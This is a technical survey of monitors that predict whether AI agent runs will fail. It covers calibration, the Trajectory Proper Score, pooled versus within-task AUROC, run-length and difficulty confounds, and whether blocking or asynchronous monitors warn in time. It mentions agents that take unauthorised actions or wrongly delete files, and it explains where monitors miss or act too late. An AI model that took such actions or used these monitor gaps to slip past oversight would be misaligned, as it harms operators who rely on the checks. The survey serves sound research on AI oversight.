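Raghu and colleagues give an example in which success has probability 0.2 in half of all situations and 0.8 in the other half. A forecaster who states these probabilities and one who always says 0.5 both have a calibration error of zero. The first has a resolution of 0.09 and a Brier score of 0.16, while the second has a resolution of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. If each forecaster controls a gate with $c = b = 1$, the first gate intervenes in the half where failure has probability 0.8 and gains an average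 of 0.6 per intervention, or 0.3 per case overall. The second gate gains nothing on average, whether or not it intervenes.

Park and colleagues warn that a predictor can score well on binned errors such as ECE by collapsing to a constant. An ECE near zero is therefore no evidence that a monitor can guide a gate.

### Forecasting how a run will end

A monitor that watches a whole run has to make a new forecast at every step. Raghu and colleagues define the correct forecast at step $t$ as

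$$q_t = \mathbb{P}^{\pi}(Y = 1 \mid H_t),$$

where $Y = 1$ means that the run eventually succeeds (so $q$ now stands for success), $H_t$ is the history so far, and $\pi$ is the policy that will continue the run. The probability can fall after a mistake and rise again after a useful discovery.

In principle you can measure $q_t$ by restarting the agent many times from the same prefix. Raghu and colleagues did this for 87 runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Each run had hit a limit of seven steps, and they restarted it from that point up to ten times. On average 24% of the continuations succeeded, but two thirds of the prefixes never led to a success, and 23% led to one more than half the time.

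The $\pi$ in the formula is easy to overlook. If a weaker agent takes over halfway through, the history stays the same but the chance of success drops. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this effect from ordinary prediction error. If a monitor learned from runs that policy $\pi_1$ completed and now watches policy $\pi_2$, the error of its forecast $F_t$ is

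$$F_t - q_t^{\pi_2} = (F_t - q_t^{\pi_1}) + (q_t^{\pi_1} - q_t^{\pi_2}).$$

Better training can shrink the first bracket but not the second. To test this, Qiao and colleagues had a weak model complete partial solutions to geometry problems, 16 times each. The monitor's forecasts were too high on average, even though the problems came from the same collection as its training data. The forecasts were even further off on an unfamiliar set of problems, but in that test both the problems and the policy had changed.

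Adding a gate also changes the policy. Suppose a monitor correctly estimates that the agent, left alone, has a 30% chance of success at step five. If the gate then undoes a bad action and raises the chance to 50%, the monitor's forecast will no longer match the success rate, even though it was right for the agent it was trained on. The forecast at step two also becomes wrong, because the chance of success at that point now depends on whether the gate will intervene later.

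### The Trajectory Proper Score

To evaluate forecasts made throughout a run, Raghu and colleagues score each one against the final outcome and add up the results:

$$\text{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, S(F_t, Y).$$

They call this the Trajectory Proper Score. $S$ can be any strictly proper rule for scoring a single forecast. They mainly use the log score, which is $\log F_t$ if the run succeeds and $\log(1 - F_t)$ if it fails. Log scores are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and the best possible score is zero. The weights $w_t$ add up to 1 and usually decline over the run, because early errors have more time to affect what the agent does. For a run of three steps, the weights are ½, ⅓ and ⅙. Forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 then score −0.48 if the run succeeds and −1.13 if it fails.

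"Strictly proper" means that only the true probabilities give the best expected score. For a fixed history at step $t$, the expected log score is $q_t \log F_t + (1-q_t)\log(1-F_t)$. Its slope, $q_t/F_t - (1-q_t)/(1-F_t)$, is zero only at the maximum, $F_t = q_t$. Any other forecast lowers the expected score at that step, and because every weight is positive, no other step can make up for the loss. The proof treats each history separately, so it holds even though the steps of a run depend heavily on one another.

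Many evaluations reduce a run's forecasts to one number, such as the last, the average or the lowest, before computing a calibration error or a Brier score. Calibration error does not measure resolution. A Brier score for the last forecast ignores the earlier forecasts, which are the ones a gate could still have used.

Averaging forecasts across steps even rewards false ones. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 at step one and moves to either 0.7 or 0.3 at step two. Honest forecasts average 0.6 or 0.4, but the average gets the best expected Brier score at 0.7 or 0.3. A forecaster can reach those averages by stating 0.9 or 0.1 at step two. If the evaluation uses the lowest forecast instead, the forecaster scores better by claiming certain success at step one, because then only the step-two forecast counts. A gate would then act on these false forecasts.

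Raghu and colleagues compared the scores on an agent running Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. They recalibrated the agent's stated confidence by fitting an S-shaped curve to half of the runs and applying it to the other half, and vice versa. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that the agent researches in Wikipedia:

| Benchmark | Runs | Succeeded | AUROC, raw | AUROC, recalibrated | TPS, raw | TPS, recalibrated | TPS, always stating the success rate |
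|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 2,229 | 84% | 0.701 | 0.709 | −0.569 | −0.425 | −0.436 |
| Tau2-Bench | 201 | 44% | 0.623 | 0.611 | −6.351 | −0.679 | −0.687 |
| HotpotQA | 1,529 | 58% | 0.556 | 0.544 | −2.642 | −0.677 | −0.679 |

On Tau2-Bench, the agent mostly stated a confidence of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, which recalibration changed to 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47. TPS rose by 5.67 nats, while AUROC changed slightly, and only because each half of the data had its own recalibration curve. Much of the TPS increase comes from using the log score, which deducts 13.8 nats when the agent claims certain success on a run that fails, even with probabilities capped at 0.999999. With the Brier score, the average loss fell from 0.543 to 0.243.

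The recalibrated confidence barely beat a constant forecast of the success rate, by 0.011 nats on StrategyQA, 0.008 on Tau2-Bench and 0.002 on HotpotQA. None of the four signals from token probabilities beat it by more than 0.008. Recalibration fixed the reliability of these signals, but they had very little resolution. The weights may understate these margins because they favour early steps, when less information is available.

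The fourth benchmark, WebShop, simulates an online shop. Only 163 of 500 runs ended with a known result. Another 145 reached the 30-step limit, and Raghu and colleagues excluded the 192 that stopped early because the agent's output was malformed. Counting the 145 unfinished runs as failures raised the average score of the recalibrated confidence from −0.816 to −0.657, but lowered the score of another signal, whose forecasts averaged 0.70, by 2.07 nats.

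Counting every unfinished run as a failure favors low forecasts, but some of those runs might have succeeded. On HotpotQA, using the measured success rates of the continued runs instead lowered the score from −0.469 to −0.574. The method also assumes that a run's prospects don't influence when it stops, so it doesn't apply to runs stopped by a monitor.

### Agents the monitor has never seen

Because the correct forecast depends on the agent, a monitor calibrated for the agents it was trained on can be miscalibrated for a new one. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that reduces the cost of benchmarks by stopping a run once its outcome seems clear. They tested it on each agent after training it only on the others. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, it stopped about 35% of runs with 95% accuracy. Stopping these runs early changed an agent's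 measured success rate by only 1.1 percentage points on average.

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tests whether such averages hide errors for particular agents. Cao trained a predictor of the same design on public runs of SWE-bench Verified by ten models. It stops a run when its confidence in either success or failure reaches 95%. Across all agents, its confidence in success was 1.9 percentage points too high. For gpt-5-mini, however, it stopped 235 runs as successes with an average confidence of about 97%, and only 78% of them succeeded.

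The predictor's confidence in failure was 10.6 points too high overall. Cao adjusted the forecasts for each agent's actual success rate, which an operator would know only in hindsight. This cut the overall error for failures to 4.2 points, but errors of 14.2 points remained for gpt-5-mini's successes and 10.5 points for claude-opus-4.6's failures.

Differences in training could have caused these errors, since a slightly different predictor had scored each agent. Cao therefore left out two agents at a time and applied one predictor to both, for all 45 pairs. The median difference between the two agents' errors was 1.8 points for successes and 3.9 for failures, below the 5-point threshold Cao had set in advance for a widespread problem. But the errors for gpt-5-mini and claude-opus-4.6 persisted, with medians of 13.8 and 11.1 points, and were always in the same direction.

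Calibration transferred fairly well to most agents and badly to a few. Cao selected the two persistent errors from 20 combinations of agent and forecast and confirmed them on the same data, so their size is probably somewhat exaggerated. Results on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, were inconclusive. The predictor never reached the confidence needed to call a success for gpt-5-mini. For claude-opus-4.6 it called 45 failures, with an error of 6.2 points and an interval from −10.9 to 25.6.

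### Can local data fix it?

An operator could recalibrate the monitor on their own agent and tasks, which can make its scores more accurate as probabilities. Park and colleagues reduced one model's ECE on unfamiliar competition problems from 0.51 to 0.07 by fine-tuning the monitor's output layer, which let the correction depend on the problem and the step. Simpler methods, which apply the same correction to every case with a given score, typically failed on those problems.

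The local data must also include enough of the runs that the gate would stop. Cao's predictor stopped only 41 of claude-opus-4.6's roughly 500 runs as failures. With 41 cases and an accuracy of about 85%, an operator would know the true rate only to within about 11 percentage points either way, which is as large as the error in question. Cao did not test any recalibration method.

Even with unlimited data, recalibration can't add resolution, meaning it can't distinguish cases that have different risks but the same score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that recalibrating and using the threshold $c/(c+b)$ gives the best decisions possible from the score alone. The remaining loss comes from treating those cases alike, and it matters most when the score is close to the threshold. In their hate-speech tests, more elaborate recalibration methods did no better than a standard one, but fine-tuning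 and other methods that went back to the text improved decisions further.

The Tau2-Bench agent's recalibrated confidence ranged from 0.33 to 0.47, so its estimated risk of failure was always between 53% and 67%. A gate with a threshold below 53% would intervene in every run, and one with a threshold above 67% would never intervene. The signal could therefore affect the decision only if the operator thinks the benefit of a justified intervention is between about 0.5 and 0.9 times the harm of a needless one.

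Recordings of an agent working without a gate also contain no information about $b$, because nobody intervened. Suppose a failed run carries a loss of 5 and an intervention a loss of 1. If intervening always rescues a failing run, $b$ is 4 and the threshold is 20%. If it rescues two in five failing runs, $b$ is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If it rescues one in five, $b$ is zero and intervening is never worthwhile, even when failure is certain.

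The chance of rescue may also vary with the risk. Suppose interventions rescue two in five failing runs when the risk is 60%, but only one in ten when it is 95%, because most of those runs are already past saving. The gate should then act on the first group and not the second. No single threshold on the probability of failure can do that, even if every probability is exactly right.

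## Telling hard tasks from failing runs

An AUROC compares every failed run in a test set with every successful one, and most of those comparisons pair runs from different tasks. But a gate that stops an agent and restarts it on the same task helps only if it stops the attempts that are going worse than a new attempt would.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the gap with two SWE-bench Verified bugs from Django, a web framework. One agent attempted each bug ten times, fixing the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens in each run and scores it by its task's failure rate, which is 0.1 for the first bug and 0.9 for the second. Its AUROC is 0.900 over all 20 runs but 0.500 for either bug alone, because all ten runs have the same score and every pair is a tie.

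### Pooled and within-task AUROC

The 20 runs form 100 pairs, each with one failure and one success. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly, because the failure is on the hard bug and the success is on the easy one. It ranks one pair wrongly, because the failure is on the easy bug and the success is on the hard one. The other 18 pairs are ties, because both runs are of the same task. Each tie counts as half a point, so the predictor scores 90 out of 100.

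The same bookkeeping works for any test set. Let $F_u$ and $S_u$ be the numbers of failed and successful runs for one combination $u$ of task and model. The share of pairs in which both runs have the same task and model is

$$w = \frac{\sum_u F_u S_u}{\bigl(\sum_u F_u\bigr)\bigl(\sum_u S_u\bigr)},$$

and the AUROC splits accordingly:

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

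$A_{\text{pool}}$ is the pooled AUROC, computed over all runs. $A_{\text{within}}$ is the within-task AUROC, which counts only pairs of runs with the same task and model, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ covers all other pairs. For the two bugs, $w$ is 0.18 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 81/82, or about 0.988.

If all $T$ tasks have the same number of runs and the same failure rate, $w$ is $1/T$, so it shrinks as a benchmark adds tasks, however often the agent repeats each one. In real collections, $w$ is usually lower than this because tasks that an agent always solves or never solves contribute no same-task pairs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report values between 0.0034% and 0.068%. Even at 0.068%, a monitor that went from guessing to perfectly ranking the runs within every task, with no change in comparisons between tasks, would raise its pooled AUROC by only 0.0003.

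In practice, a monitor that detects failing runs would also rank more of the cross-task pairs correctly. A high pooled AUROC is compatible with real detection but isn't evidence of it. Many studies run each problem only once, which makes $w$ zero. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) points out that differences in difficulty alone could then produce any AUROC.

### High scores without reading the run

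To test how well task difficulty alone predicts failure, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built what they call a difficulty oracle, which scores each run by the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the same task. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on the collection of 80,036 coding runs, slightly above the usual range for published failure predictors, and 0.974 on the collection of 67,074 runs. When comparing runs within a task, they give every run the same rate, so the oracle's AUROC is exactly 0.500.

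The pattern also appears outside coding. On the customer-service tasks of tau2-bench, the oracle's median was 0.855 across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent setup. Bulut applied the same idea to 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Scoring each solution by whether the model's other attempts at the same problem were correct gave an AUROC of 0.873, although 92% of the problems had only one other attempt.

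An oracle needs earlier attempts, which an operator may not have. A predictor that used only the bug report's text and the software project's name reached AUROCs of just 0.598 and 0.616 on the two large coding collections. On LiveClawBench, which has 134 assistant tasks in ten domains, the benchmark's own difficulty labels and domains gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826, while predictors that used the runs themselves reached 0.73 to 0.75. Adding which of the 17 models made the run raised the 0.826 only to 0.845, so most of the differences between these runs came from the tasks.

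### What the first steps reveal

Within-task AUROC uses only tasks with both successes and failures. In these collections, between 22% and 41% of the combinations of task and model had both, and the figures below apply only to those.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on the text and behaviour of each run's first few turns, and tested them only on tasks not used in training. They also tested other teams' monitors. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) condenses recorded runs into a diagram of states and transitions, and reports AUROCs of up to 0.94 for predicting failure from it. The original code was unavailable, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the method. Their version scored 0.806 on complete coding runs, slightly above the published 0.799. They used the released features for EarlyEval, Shi and colleagues' benchmark predictor.

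| Predictor | Collection | Turns or steps used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty oracle | 80,036 runs | 0 | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Their own | 80,036 runs | 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Their own | 80,036 runs | 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Their own | 80,036 runs | 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Their own | 80,036 runs | 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Their own | 67,074 runs | 2 to 20 | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
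| *Automata from Agent Traces*, rebuilt | 80,036 runs | 1 | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| Shi and colleagues | 67,074 runs | 0 | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
| Shi and colleagues | 67,074 runs | whole run | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |

On the second collection, the paper's own predictors could not distinguish failing runs from successful runs of the same task, even after twenty turns. On the first collection, the rebuilt automaton monitor scored higher when tested at a fixed percentage of each finished run, but much of the gain came from the run's final length, which isn't available to a live monitor.

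These results don't count against EarlyEval as an inexpensive way to score benchmarks. Its inputs include the task description and, where a benchmark provides them, the size of the reference solution and the task's difficulty rating. Information about the task is just as useful as information about the run for estimating an agent's overall success rate. But a gate that used EarlyEval's early scores to pick out failing attempts would perform close to chance.

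A model's activations might contain early warnings of failure that its visible behaviour doesn't. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that simple probes predict failure from the first round of interaction. They kept training and test tasks separate, which stops a probe from memorising tasks but not from recognising that an unfamiliar one is hard. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained similar probes on two open models, each of which attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times. The probes could identify the software project almost perfectly, but their average within-task AUROCs were 0.513 and 0.509, where 0.5 is chance.

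For the first of those models, the data were enough to detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, so a strong early signal is unlikely, but a weak one, such as 0.53, remains possible. The agents in *Doomed from the Start* were also smaller models, working in a crafting game and a simulated shop, and their failures may in fact be easier to predict early.

Bulut ran a more direct test on a model that solves maths problems, with 256 attempts per problem. A probe on the activations at the fourth token of the answer had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, about the same as an earlier published result. When attempts were compared only with others at the same problem, across the 22 problems with enough failures, it scored 0.496, which is close to chance. By the sixteenth token, even the pooled figure was close to chance. Bulut's explanation is that the first activations still reflect the wording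 of the problem, and that this information fades as the model writes.

Bulut then trained a probe to separate failed from successful attempts at the same problem. It did no better than chance at the fourth token and reached 0.556 at the thirty-second. Most of the signal came from three of the 22 problems. In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning first.

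### Later steps and weaker agents

The within-task signal gets stronger as a run goes on. Among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after the first turn to 0.598 after the tenth, so the rise in the table is not due only to short runs dropping out. Training a predictor directly on pairs from the same task helped a little, giving 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five.

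Some signals for reasoning models do much better, but they use most or all of the answer. *ReasonOps* (2026) classifies the steps of a completed chain of reasoning and reaches a within-problem AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.512 when the model judges its own reasoning. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) cuts each chain three quarters of the way through, has the model generate the rest again and checks whether it reaches the same answer. Correct answers reappear more often than wrong ones, which gave within-problem AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80 in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. These results show that information about individual attempts exists, but the prefix method has to generate part of the answer twice. With an agent, the operator would also have to restore the files or web pages to their earlier state.

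Failures also seem harder to predict in stronger agents. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the correlation between capability and within-task AUROC was −0.66. The weakest model's failures were fairly predictable, with an AUROC of 0.832, while the AUROCs for the two strongest models were 0.444 and 0.490. These per-model figures are rough, because the benchmark has only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 60 per model. But the three Llama models behind the 80,036 coding runs fit the same pattern. After ten turns, within-task AUROC was 0.636 for the smallest and 0.569 for the largest. The models differ in more than capability, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues claim only an association.

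### Run length

Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found differences of 12.6% to 82.5%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Any signal that grows with run length can therefore achieve a respectable AUROC.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a monitor on a customer-service agent. The monitor compares the agent's activations at each step with those from successful runs and uses the largest distance as the run's score. Its AUROC over 660 runs, 64 of them successful, was 0.787. Transcript length alone had an AUROC of 0.640, and the number of steps had 0.716. After they removed the part of the monitor's score that transcript length could predict, its AUROC fell to 0.679.

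Part of this link may come from how the monitor calculates its score, since a run with more steps has more chances to produce one large distance. The adjustment used transcript length instead of the number of steps, which was the better predictor, so the remaining 0.679 may still partly reflect the number of steps. That figure also pools different tasks, so it may partly reflect their difficulty too.

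Length is an unreliable signal even within this one benchmark. Transcript length scored 0.740 on airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, but 0.456 on retail tasks, where failed runs were slightly shorter. Signals that seem unrelated to length can also depend on it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in a model's answers to maths problems. The count's AUROC fell from 0.807 to 0.474 after an adjustment for answer length.

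Task difficulty explains much of the connection between run length and failure in coding. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%, because hard tasks take more steps and fail more often. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. This may partly reflect stronger agents working more thoroughly.

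Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same agent on the same task. The amount of text a run had produced by its first, third, fifth or tenth turn had a within-task AUROC of 0.502 to 0.503, about chance level. In pooled comparisons, the same simple measure beat their best activation probe by 0.03 to 0.09.

Adjusting a score for run length can also discard evidence of failure, because an agent that is stuck in a loop runs longer. Comparing the monitor with a rule that only counts steps avoids this problem. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a coding-agent monitor that raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. The monitor's training data included pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task at a similar stage. At a false positive rate of about 5%, the monitor saved 20.4% of one agent's tokens, and the step-counting rule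 saved 11.4%. The monitor was clearly detecting more than length. But stopping runs of hopeless tasks also saves tokens, so the savings don't show how well the monitor separates successful from failed attempts at the same task.

### Stopping runs or choosing tasks

Suppose a new attempt at a task succeeds with probability $q$ and costs $k$ tokens, while the current run succeeds with probability $r$ and needs another $k'$ tokens. Restarting makes better use of tokens only if

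$$\frac{q}{k} > \frac{r}{k'}.$$

If the monitor's signal reflects only task difficulty, an alarm gives no reason to think that $r$ is lower than $q$. Part of the current run is already done, so $k'$ is normally smaller than $k$ and continuing is the better choice, even on the hardest tasks. On the hard Django bug, the predictor from the beginning of this section would restart every run, and each new run would again have a 10% chance of success.

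An operator can also abandon a task and spend the tokens on another one. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated this choice with recorded runs. At each turn, a policy picks a task, and the simulation draws one of that task's recorded runs at random, deducts the run's tokens from the budget and returns its outcome. Solved tasks leave the pool. The goal is to solve as many different tasks as possible before the tokens run out.

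The simplest policy attempts the tasks in rotation. Another policy, called allocation, estimates each task's chance of success from another model's results and updates the estimate after each attempt. It favours tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token. For one of the two open models, with a budget of 2 million tokens, rotation solved 53 of the 500 tasks and allocation solved 162. A policy given every task's true success rate in advance solved 173.

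They then tried stopping runs of the other open model after five turns, using the rebuilt automaton monitor on 250 tasks. They chose the alarm thresholds on a separate set of tasks. Stopping runs without allocation solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocation, depending on the budget, and was no better than plain rotation. Allocation with the monitor solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks than allocation alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

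They simulated monitors with a chosen within-task AUROC after five turns to find out how good a monitor would have to be. With a budget of 10 million tokens, stopping runs improved on allocation alone only when the within-task AUROC was at least about 0.84. With 5 million, the threshold was about 0.93. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55. If a monitor makes most of its mistakes on hard tasks, the requirement rises to between 0.90 and 1.00. On the collection of 67,074 runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, and became useful only at 25 million. The requirement is probably so high because a policy that already picks promising tasks leaves few failing runs to stop.

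These thresholds depend on the benchmark and the budget, and the simulation involved no live agent. Allocation also relied on each task's average token use, calculated from the complete recordings, which a new deployment would not have. But the simulation also favored stopping runs, because it counted only the tokens a stopped run had already used as a loss, even if the run would have succeeded.

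### Decisions that depend on difficulty

A monitor that mostly measures difficulty is useful when the operator has to choose between tasks. In the simulation, allocation tripled the number of solved tasks without any information about how a run was going. But the difficulty estimates have to suit the agent. The two open models' success rates on the same tasks had a correlation of 0.86, so results from one were a good guide to the other. On the collection of 67,074 runs, allocation with 2 million tokens solved 46 tasks when it started from the results of different models on different software, compared with 52 when it started with no information.

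Knowing how hard a question is also helps to decide how much effort to spend on it. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied four measures of how certain a model is of its next token. In all five models they tested, each measure separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right answers from wrong answers to the same question. The information about difficulty was available early in an answer, while the weaker information about correctness came mostly near the end.

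They therefore used early certainty to decide how many answers to generate for each question, and late certainty to weight each answer's vote. This used 82.4% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 256 answers to every question, and accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.5%.

Stopping a run because its task is hard can make sense when nothing revealed the difficulty beforehand. In *Doomed from the Start*, probes over the first six rounds saved up to 60% of generated tokens while letting about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded finish. For an operator who only wants to spend less, it matters little whether the probes detected a failing attempt or a hard task.

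Pooled AUROC is also the more relevant measure when a gate sends work to someone whose chances of success don't depend on what the agent finds hard. Suppose an engineer could fix either Django bug. The predictor that ignores the runs would send all ten attempts at the hard bug to the engineer and leave the easy one to the agent. It would make the right decision on 18 of the 20 runs, sending the engineer one that was going to succeed and leaving the agent one that was going to fail.

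## Whether the warning comes in time

A predictor that ignores the run can predict failure before the run starts, but a monitor that looks for signs of failure in the run has to wait for them to appear, and by then the agent may already have done the damage. The cost formulas for gates assumed that the monitor scores every action before the agent takes it. Many monitors don't, and an AUROC over finished runs doesn't show whether a monitor does.

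### Usable detection

An alarm is usable if there is still time to respond to it:

$$t_{\text{alarm}} + t_{\text{response}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time of the first irreversible step. The response time runs from the alarm until the agent stops. If the gate escalates to a person, this includes the time that person takes to read the alert.

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files in 100 of 1,000 runs. The monitor flags 90 of those 100 runs by the time they end, so its offline true positive rate is 0.90. But the alarm comes before the deletion in only 30 of those 90, so the true positive rate for a gate meant to block the deletion is 0.30.

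Suppose the monitor also interrupts 45 of the 900 good runs. Offline, this is one false alarm for every two true ones, but in use the monitor interrupts three good runs for every two deletions it prevents.

The 60 late alarms may still be useful, because an operator can restore a backup or at least keep the agent from deleting more. The value of this repair has to be estimated separately from the value of prevention.

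Which step counts as irreversible depends on what the operator wants to avoid. If a research agent's only product is an answer, the irreversible step is handing over the answer, so an alarm at the very end of the run is early enough. If the operator wants to avoid wasting tokens, every step is irreversible, because used tokens can't be recovered.

### Blocking and asynchronous monitors

A blocking monitor, such as Claude Code's classifier for risky actions, makes each action wait until it has been scored. An asynchronous monitor scores actions while the agent keeps working, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but its alarm can come after the action has run.

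OpenAI runs an asynchronous monitor for developers who build agents on its models. According to OpenAI's undated guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when it does something consequential, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. The guide warns that an action may already have finished by the time the monitor finds a problem, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. Developers should therefore keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

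Whether the monitor can stop anything depends on how the developer's software connects to the model. If the connection lets OpenAI recognise successive requests as one conversation, the system can block the next request. Some other requests only produce an alert, and the monitor doesn't cover one older interface. OpenAI tells developers to check their own records even when an alert shows that a block was registered, because this doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. False alarms also do harm, because there is no general way to resume a stopped conversation.

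The delay before an asynchronous alarm depends on the monitor's speed. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) timed two kinds of monitor on agents that sometimes take unauthorised actions. A language model that read the agent's reasoning needed 33 seconds per action. A linear probe on the agent's activations needed 32 to 97 milliseconds, including an extra pass through the agent's model.

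One of the agents, gpt-oss, took 5.8 seconds per turn. If the slow monitor ran alongside it, the agent could complete five more turns before the verdict on the first one arrived, not counting the time the agent's tools take. If the agent instead waited for each verdict before continuing, each turn would take almost seven times as long. Fayyazi and colleagues suggest screening every action with the probe and sending only the flagged ones to a slower model or a person.

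### Confidence during a research task

A fast monitor doesn't help if the signal itself comes late. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked several signals through long research runs. They tested five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on 200 questions from BrowseComp (which requires persistent searching for obscure facts), 289 from its Chinese counterpart, and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). The agents could search the web and open pages, with up to 80 tool calls per run. Each model attempted each question eight times and stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step.

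At the last step, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark (range 0.74 to 0.92). Halfway through the run, neither stated confidence nor any of the four signals from token probabilities averaged more than 0.60. At 90% of the run, all five were still below 0.70.

Processing the signals differently barely helped. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway figure to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than confidence alone at any point.

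Halfway through a run, raising an alarm at any confidence below 90 caught 96% of the failing runs, but only 64% of the alarms were correct. Because 62% of all runs failed, an operator could have done almost as well by stopping every run. At the end of the run, the same threshold caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of its alarms were correct.

The prompt's wording may explain part of the weak early results. In the main experiments, the model estimated how likely the current step was to turn up useful information, not how likely the run was to succeed. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts about the final answer, on one model and two benchmarks, and found the same late rise. With both prompts, however, the model estimated the chance of success if the agent continued on its current path. A gate needs the chance that the agent will succeed by any path, including one it hasn't thought of yet.

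Other signals can do better early on. Li and colleagues had a second model read one agent's BrowseComp runs and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, the second model's AUROC was 0.680, against 0.560 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.933 against 0.806.

### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to what they call path switching, where the agent drops one line of search and tries another. In one example, the agent must find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searches for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters whose students won the Nobel Prize, then for a combination of the two. Its confidence falls from 70 to 55 along the way. The combined search leads to the right man, Francis L. Bartels, and confidence rises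 to 85 and then 95. A gate that stopped the run at 55 would have ended it one step before the agent found him.

They counted switches by searching the transcripts for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". This method misses about a quarter of the switches but almost never reports a false one. It found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run, and in 37% of Humanity's Last Exam runs. During the five steps before the last switch, confidence was almost unrelated to whether the answer would be right. Over the five steps after it, the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5.

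Differences in question difficulty don't explain this rise. For one model on BrowseComp, Li and colleagues grouped the questions as easy, medium or hard. In each group, the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.57 one step before the last switch and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it.

This is weaker evidence for path switching than it looks, because steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence becomes informative. Some of the rise would appear even if switching had no effect. A live monitor can't use the pattern either, because the last switch can be identified only after the run ends.

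A comparison with a different kind of task supports the explanation from another direction. TerminalBench 2.0 has 89 tasks in which the agent runs commands on a computer. Searching the web leaves nothing behind, but a command can change files that later steps depend on, which makes it harder to start afresh on a new path. Half of the TerminalBench runs contained a switch, with an average of 2.1 per run. Stated confidence was also informative much earlier:

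| Model | Research, 20% of run | Research, 50% | Research, end | TerminalBench, 20% | TerminalBench, 50% | TerminalBench, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.852 | 0.660 | 0.717 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.851 | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.855 | 0.674 | 0.655 | 0.851 |

Early warnings matter most when actions have lasting effects, but this result may not hold generally. The AUROCs are pooled over tasks of varying difficulty, so they may only reflect that the agents were less confident on the harder tasks from the beginning. On other coding benchmarks, early within-task signals were close to chance.

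### Interrupting midway or restarting afterwards

Since the best signal in the research tasks comes at the end, Li and colleagues tested whether it is better to wait for it. They compared two existing methods on two models and all three benchmarks. The first method interrupts the agent when its confidence at any step falls below 80. The agent then reflects and makes a new plan, repeating this until its confidence recovers or it runs out of steps. The second method lets the agent finish. If its final confidence is below 90, the agent is told that its answer was probably wrong and starts again from scratch, for up to ten attempts in total.

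For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more accurate answers than interrupting in all six combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy also rose with each further attempt. Li and colleagues recommend restarting for research agents, partly because an interruption might disturb an agent that was about to change course on its own.

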